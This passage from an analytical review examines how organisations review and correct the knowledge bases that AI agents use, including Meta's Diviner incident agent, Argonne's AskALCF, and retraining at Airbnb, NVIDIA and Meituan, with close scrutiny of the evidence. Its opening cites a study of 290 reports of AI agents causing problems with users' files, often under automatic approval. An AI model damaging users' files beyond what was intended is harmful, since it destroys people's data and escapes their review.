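Human approval is the last safeguard in both Meta's system and RAID, whereas *Living Context Graphs* used a model for this step. Human approval works only if the reviewer checks the edit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A knowledge-base edit is easier to read than a command, but reviewers may still be tempted to approve a list of 43 revised drug descriptions without checking it.

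Reviewers who examine a proposed edit can still defer to the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A knowledge-base tool that has proposed good edits for months could build the same trust.

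Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received sound ones. The newsletter AI-Rx gives their average scores as 73.3% and 84.9%.

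The experts in *EduPanel* (2026) reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers of knowledge-base edits did equally well and 10 in every 100 proposed edits were wrong, they would approve five or six wrong edits and reject nine good ones. Noticing an error also didn't reliably lead the experts to act on it. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

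An organisation can measure its own reviewers in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that software will block if someone approves it. In a drug dictionary, the planted edit could give isotretinoin the description of tretinoin. A reviewer who approves it within seconds probably hasn't compared the two names.

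## What deployed systems have recorded

Only records from deployed systems cover working conditions, where reviewers fit each approval around other duties and an engineer needs a diagnosis before the service recovers. The most detailed record is *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that diagnoses failures in the systems Meta uses to rank and recommend content. The agent has worked on several thousand incidents. People revise the knowledge base it reads after it fails, as they do for Meta's compliance agent.

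### Old incidents as hypotheses

In one class of incident, the servers that run a machine-learning model suddenly reject requests and their processes keep stopping. The cause varied between incidents and could be a fault in another service, test traffic, a new software version or requests in an incompatible format. The checks for distinguishing these causes stayed much the same, so Diviner reuses the checks and treats each past cause as a guess.

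Its store holds a "failure signature" for each reviewed incident. Software condenses the incident into its context, symptoms, cause and repair, along with the evidence that distinguished this cause from others. The store also holds skills and workflows written by the engineers who own each service. A skill covers one check, and a workflow connects checks into a strategy for a type of incident. Every skill and workflow has an owner, a version and a stated scope.

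When an alert arrives, a lead agent picks a workflow and retrieves similar incidents from a store. The store indexes symptoms and causes separately, so a search can find an incident with the same symptoms but a different cause. The lead agent sends questions to worker agents and can add, reorder or drop steps as results come in. Only evidence from the current incident may support or refute a hypothesis, and a query that timed out doesn't count as evidence that a symptom is absent. Another agent checks the conclusion against the recorded evidence before the report goes to the engineers, who decide what to repair.

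These rules guard against copying past causes, a problem seen in the bank-incident experiment. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often Diviner still follows a misleading precedent.

### How often Diviner found the cause

After the incident, a model compares the saved investigation with the cause that the engineers settled on. It gives separate scores for the exact cause, for useful direction (narrowing the search to the right subsystem or type of failure) and for groundedness (how well the claims follow from the cited evidence). Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. Its groundedness averaged 80%, which is a mean score and not the share of reports free of unsupported claims.

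| Type of cause | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic and scaling | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slow performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Too little capacity | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code changes and defects | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Publishing of models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| Memory leaks | 30% | 45% | 66% |
| Rollout of experiments | 25% | 36% | 62% |

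The overall figures can't be an average of these rows. Only one row reaches 80% for groundedness, and its rate for exact causes is 55%. The overall figures must include other categories or weight the cases differently, and the paper doesn't explain which.

Incidents were scored only if they also had a reliable reviewed cause and a usable record of the investigation. The results therefore exclude incidents that the engineers never explained, and Diviner may do worse on those. Two experts scored a sample to check the judging model, but the paper doesn't report how closely they agreed with it or how many cases were scored in total.

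Ghosh and colleagues attribute the results in the weakest categories largely to missing data, such as a history of when each experiment reached which users. A skill can't make up for missing data, so they recommend first providing the data and the tools to query it, then writing skills to interpret the query results.

### Why incidents with Diviner ended sooner

Meta measures the time from detecting an incident to mitigating it, which includes diagnosis, coordination and recovery. In teams that had added their own skills and workflows, this time was about 52% shorter for incidents handled with Diviner (95% confidence interval 45.7 to 57.9). In teams that hadn't, it was about 0–10% shorter. The difference is consistent with expert procedures helping a great deal, but Ghosh and colleagues caution that differences in adoption, staffing, monitoring and incident mix may also contribute.

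Teams chose whether to write procedures. A team is more likely to do so if it has experts with time to spare, good monitoring, and failures that recur often enough to be worth documenting. All of these shorten incidents even without an agent. If a team also gained an experienced engineer during the rollout, that person's effect on incidents would look like Diviner's in a before-and-after comparison.

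The mix of incidents alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that undoing a bad change takes one hour and repairing damaged data takes six, with or without an agent. If 80% of the incidents with Diviner involve a bad change and the rest involve damaged data, those incidents take two hours on average. If the split is 40% and 60% for incidents without Diviner, they take four. Diviner would then appear to halve the time even though it had no effect. Median mitigation times for Meta's real incidents differ by more than a factor of ten, both across and within categories of cause, which is enough for the mix to matter. The confidence interval accounts for chance but doesn't correct for a difference in mix.

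Diviner's accuracy also makes it hard to credit the agent with the full 52% reduction. If it helps in 60% of incidents and doesn't affect the rest, and all incidents would otherwise take equally long, the incidents it helps with would have to become about 87% shorter to lower the average by 52%. Engineers would still have to coordinate and carry out the repair in the remaining time, roughly 13% of the original. This is only a rough check, because teams with their own procedures may get useful directions more than 60% of the time. Estimated engineering effort before mitigation was only about 15% lower, although an agent could also save time by reducing waiting rather than work.

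Meta saw a similar pattern with an older platform that didn't depend on a language-model agent. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's engineers wrote investigation procedures as ordinary programs. Incidents investigated with the platform took 20% less time to resolve on average. Teams with at least ten programs reportedly cut their times by 50% to 80%, and teams with fewer than five by 10% to 15%. Written procedures may help no matter what software runs them, or teams that write many of them may differ from the rest in other ways.

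Somani and colleagues also compared eight teams' resolution times before and after they adopted the platform. This removes lasting differences between teams, but not the tendency for an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. Five of the eight had average resolution times above 300 hours before adoption. A team may well start writing procedures after a run of slow incidents, and its average would then probably have fallen even without the platform. The results also vary more than the summary suggests. One team with 12 programs improved by only about 7%, and another's reported 56% improvement is 36% when calculated from its times before and after.

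Even without these biases, average repair times are a poor way to judge whether a new tool or process helped, as Davidovič showed with simulated incidents in the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*.

Adjusting for known differences may not solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (2022) compared 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook with two statistical methods that estimate the same effects without randomisation. The methods could draw on more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. For early steps towards a purchase, the median effect was 29% in the experiments, but 83% and 173% under the two methods. These advertising results can't be used to correct Diviner's numbers, but they show that even very rich data may leave a large bias.

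*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), an observational study of AI coding tools at one company, checked for a trend in developers' output before they adopted the tools and compared them with developers who had the same output target but never adopted them. Even with these checks, its estimates of the effect varied with the statistical method, and the largest was almost three times the smallest. Ghosh and colleagues report no comparable check of trends before adoption.

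### The same model with and without Diviner

The better evidence comes from a controlled comparison on past incidents, in which Ghosh and colleagues tested Claude with and without Diviner's system. They gave it the information available at the time of the alert, withheld later discussion and the reviewed cause, and used saved tool results where these existed.

| Set-up | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
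|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 19 | 39 | 68 |
| Claude with Diviner | 30 | 44 | 65 |
| Codex with Diviner | 31 | 47 | 74 |
| Version in daily use | 35 | 48 | 79 |

The first row follows from the reported differences. Diviner raised Claude's score for exact causes by 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20). The changes in direction and groundedness could be due to chance. Claude also finished in 52% less time on average, but this measures only how long the agent ran, and its match with the reduction in mitigation time is a coincidence.

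These are average scores out of 100, whereas the 45% from daily operation is the share of cases that passed a threshold. The incidents also differ, so the gap between 35 and 45 doesn't show that Diviner does better in live use.

The comparison tested the whole system. Besides skills, workflows and past incidents, Diviner adds a division of work between agents, rules about evidence, and saved progress. Any of these could have produced the 11-point difference. To measure the effect of the curated knowledge, the researchers would have to remove only the skills, workflows and incident records.

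This result differs from what Bi and colleagues found, which was that general agents did better than systems with hand-designed investigations. Diviner's lead agent can depart from its workflow, and the people who run the services wrote the procedures. Either difference might explain why structure helped here.

### Diviner's record of corrections

After scoring, software groups recurring failures and proposes the smallest change that might fix them. It proposes changing a skill if a check is missing, the workflow if the checks come in the wrong order, and the incident records if a precedent was misleading. If the agent couldn't get the evidence, it proposes a new or repaired tool. If the judging model made an error, it proposes changing the scoring rules instead of the agent's knowledge.

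The old and new versions then process the same saved evidence, and software checks the target cases and others that might get worse. If the new version passes, the owner sees the edit, the cases behind it, the test results and any regressions, and can approve, revise or reject the edit.

This process has run more than 100 times and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. This rate excludes proposals that failed earlier checks, which the paper doesn't count. The high rate could mean that those checks removed most of the bad proposals, or that owners approved too readily. Planting errors in some proposals, as in the tests of reviewers, would help distinguish these explanations.

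Updated skills scored 20% to 40% higher afterwards, and Diviner's overall score for direction rose by about 5%. Few incidents had occurred since the changes, and they may have been easier than the earlier ones. Software also proposes changes to skills where the agent has recently done badly. Some of those failures are bad luck, so those skills' average score would tend to rise even without an edit.

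Ghosh and colleagues say that their results "do not establish that those updates improve future investigations". They propose testing the old and new versions on later incidents that were not used to write or replay the updates. Their most encouraging example involves incidents with rejected requests. After several rounds of updates, Diviner traced later cases of this type to the upstream source within minutes. This is a useful response to a recurring failure, but there is no comparison with how the older version would have handled the same cases.

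### Argonne's test of an unchanged system

Argonne National Laboratory runs an assistant for users of its supercomputers. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) tested two repairs to it. They also reran the unchanged assistant on the same questions as a control, which Diviner's record lacks. About a quarter of its individual answers changed, so even a repair that had no effect could appear to fix some failures.

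One repair added a page about AI coding assistants, after a search of the documents found nothing on five named tools. The researchers put the page directly into the context. The share of reference facts that the assistant used rose from 0.070 to 0.202, but was only 0.060 with an unrelated page of the same size. On the four questions the page covered, the completeness score with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.118 to 0.299, while a rerun without the page scored 0.127. Answers to 64 other questions hardly changed. This is good evidence that the missing facts caused the poor answers, but users might see a smaller gain because the test skipped retrieval.

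The other repair told Claude to ask fewer unnecessary clarifying questions. Over 288 user questions, it asked for clarification 101 times instead of 128. But the number of times it should have asked and didn't rose from four to nine, which a count of unnecessary questions alone would not have shown.

Across questions drawn from real use, 76% of the facts missing from the assistant's context were already in its documents, so they didn't need a new page. The search had failed to find them, as it had with the notes behind the MSEG entry. The other 24% is an upper limit on real gaps, because the researchers searched only part of the live collection. No knowledge edit from this process has reached the live assistant yet, so all these gains come from offline tests.

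### Airbnb and NVIDIA retrained their models

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 40 customer-support workers at Airbnb gave feedback during more than 5,000 real cases. A worker saw two suggested replies, chose the better one, said whether they would use it and why, and rated the documents it was based on. The worker also flagged any knowledge the system lacked. Airbnb used this feedback to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write replies. Each update took weeks, compared with three months under the older process, in which people labelled cases outside live support work.

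| Measure | Before | Trained on older labels | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Relevant share of the top 8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Agreement with people's choice of sources | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The test used the most recent tenth of the cases, which the models hadn't trained on. It therefore shows that people's feedback helped with later cases, although it did so by changing the models' weights, not by editing knowledge base entries. The test cases came from the same live feedback process as the training data, which may favour the models trained on it.

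Much of the advantage in search seems to come from filtering the feedback rather than collecting it live. Before training, another model removed feedback that looked inconsistent. Without this filter, live feedback gave the same scores as the older labels, to three decimal places, on both search measures and on the choice of sources. This is another case in which the company's filtering mattered as much as its data collection.

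The experiment didn't test the missing-knowledge flags separately, so it can't show whether filling the gaps helped. It did show that it's better to ask for flags during the case than afterwards. Reviewers agreed with flags raised during the case 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those raised later, perhaps because workers who have just looked for a missing policy still remember which one it was. Timing made almost no difference for the other kinds of feedback.

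NVIDIA's assistant, NVInfo, answers employees' questions about subjects such as benefits, policies and holidays. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) sorted 495 thumbs-down ratings from the assistant's first three months. In 26 cases, the assistant had sent the question to the wrong part of the system. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the source for public holidays instead of company policies. The researchers estimated from a sample that it had reworded the question wrongly in about 16 more. They grouped the remaining 453 (91.5%) as "other".

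NVIDIA then replaced the models that handled these two steps without changing the knowledge store. A small retrained model chose the right source 96% of the time, the same as the much larger model it replaced, but it cost less and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Accuracy at rewording rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but another model had generated the training and test questions from just four real failures, so the gain may not carry over to the questions employees ask.

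In the same study, a judging model used to diagnose errors flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong source, but only 32 of them had been. The paper reports that the judge detected such errors accurately "at a rate of 77%", but by the paper's own counts, 77% of the flags were false alarms.

### What logs can show, and what experiments can

Logs reveal problems that experimenters might not think to include in a study. At Argonne, people opened 33 sessions with the same question, and the five largest groups of troublesome questions covered everyday tasks such as logging in and submitting jobs. A company could use such counts to decide which entries to check first. Logs also show whether experts keep maintaining a knowledge base once the project is no longer new, which a short experiment can't show.

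Deployed systems can show whether an answer comes in time to be useful. In about 100 recent incidents, Diviner took a median of seven minutes to form a useful hypothesis. Meta recently began triggering it from earlier alerts, before a problem is serious enough to count as an incident. In matched incidents, this produced results sooner 95% of the time, by a median of roughly half an hour. Replaying saved cases can't measure this, because it doesn't reproduce delays, access limits or the load on live systems.

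But logs contain only the failures that somebody noticed. NVInfo received about 2,000 questions a week, so its 1,224 ratings, good and bad, cover around 5% of them. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can also count the errors that users would miss. They can also run the same question with and without an entry, while the log of a single live incident records only one of those runs.

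A company can combine the two by running a controlled comparison on live traffic. *CARE* describes how Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, does this for its customer-service model. Before each release, Meituan compares the new version with the commercial model it would replace, and a person must approve the change. User satisfaction was 4.6 percentage points below the commercial model's at first and 1.7 points above it in the latest period. Over five rounds of retraining on its own failures, the model's rate of bad conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, although another model helped judge which conversations were bad. Like Airbnb and NVIDIA, Meituan changed the model's weights. None of these companies has published a live comparison of the same agent with an old and a corrected knowledge base.
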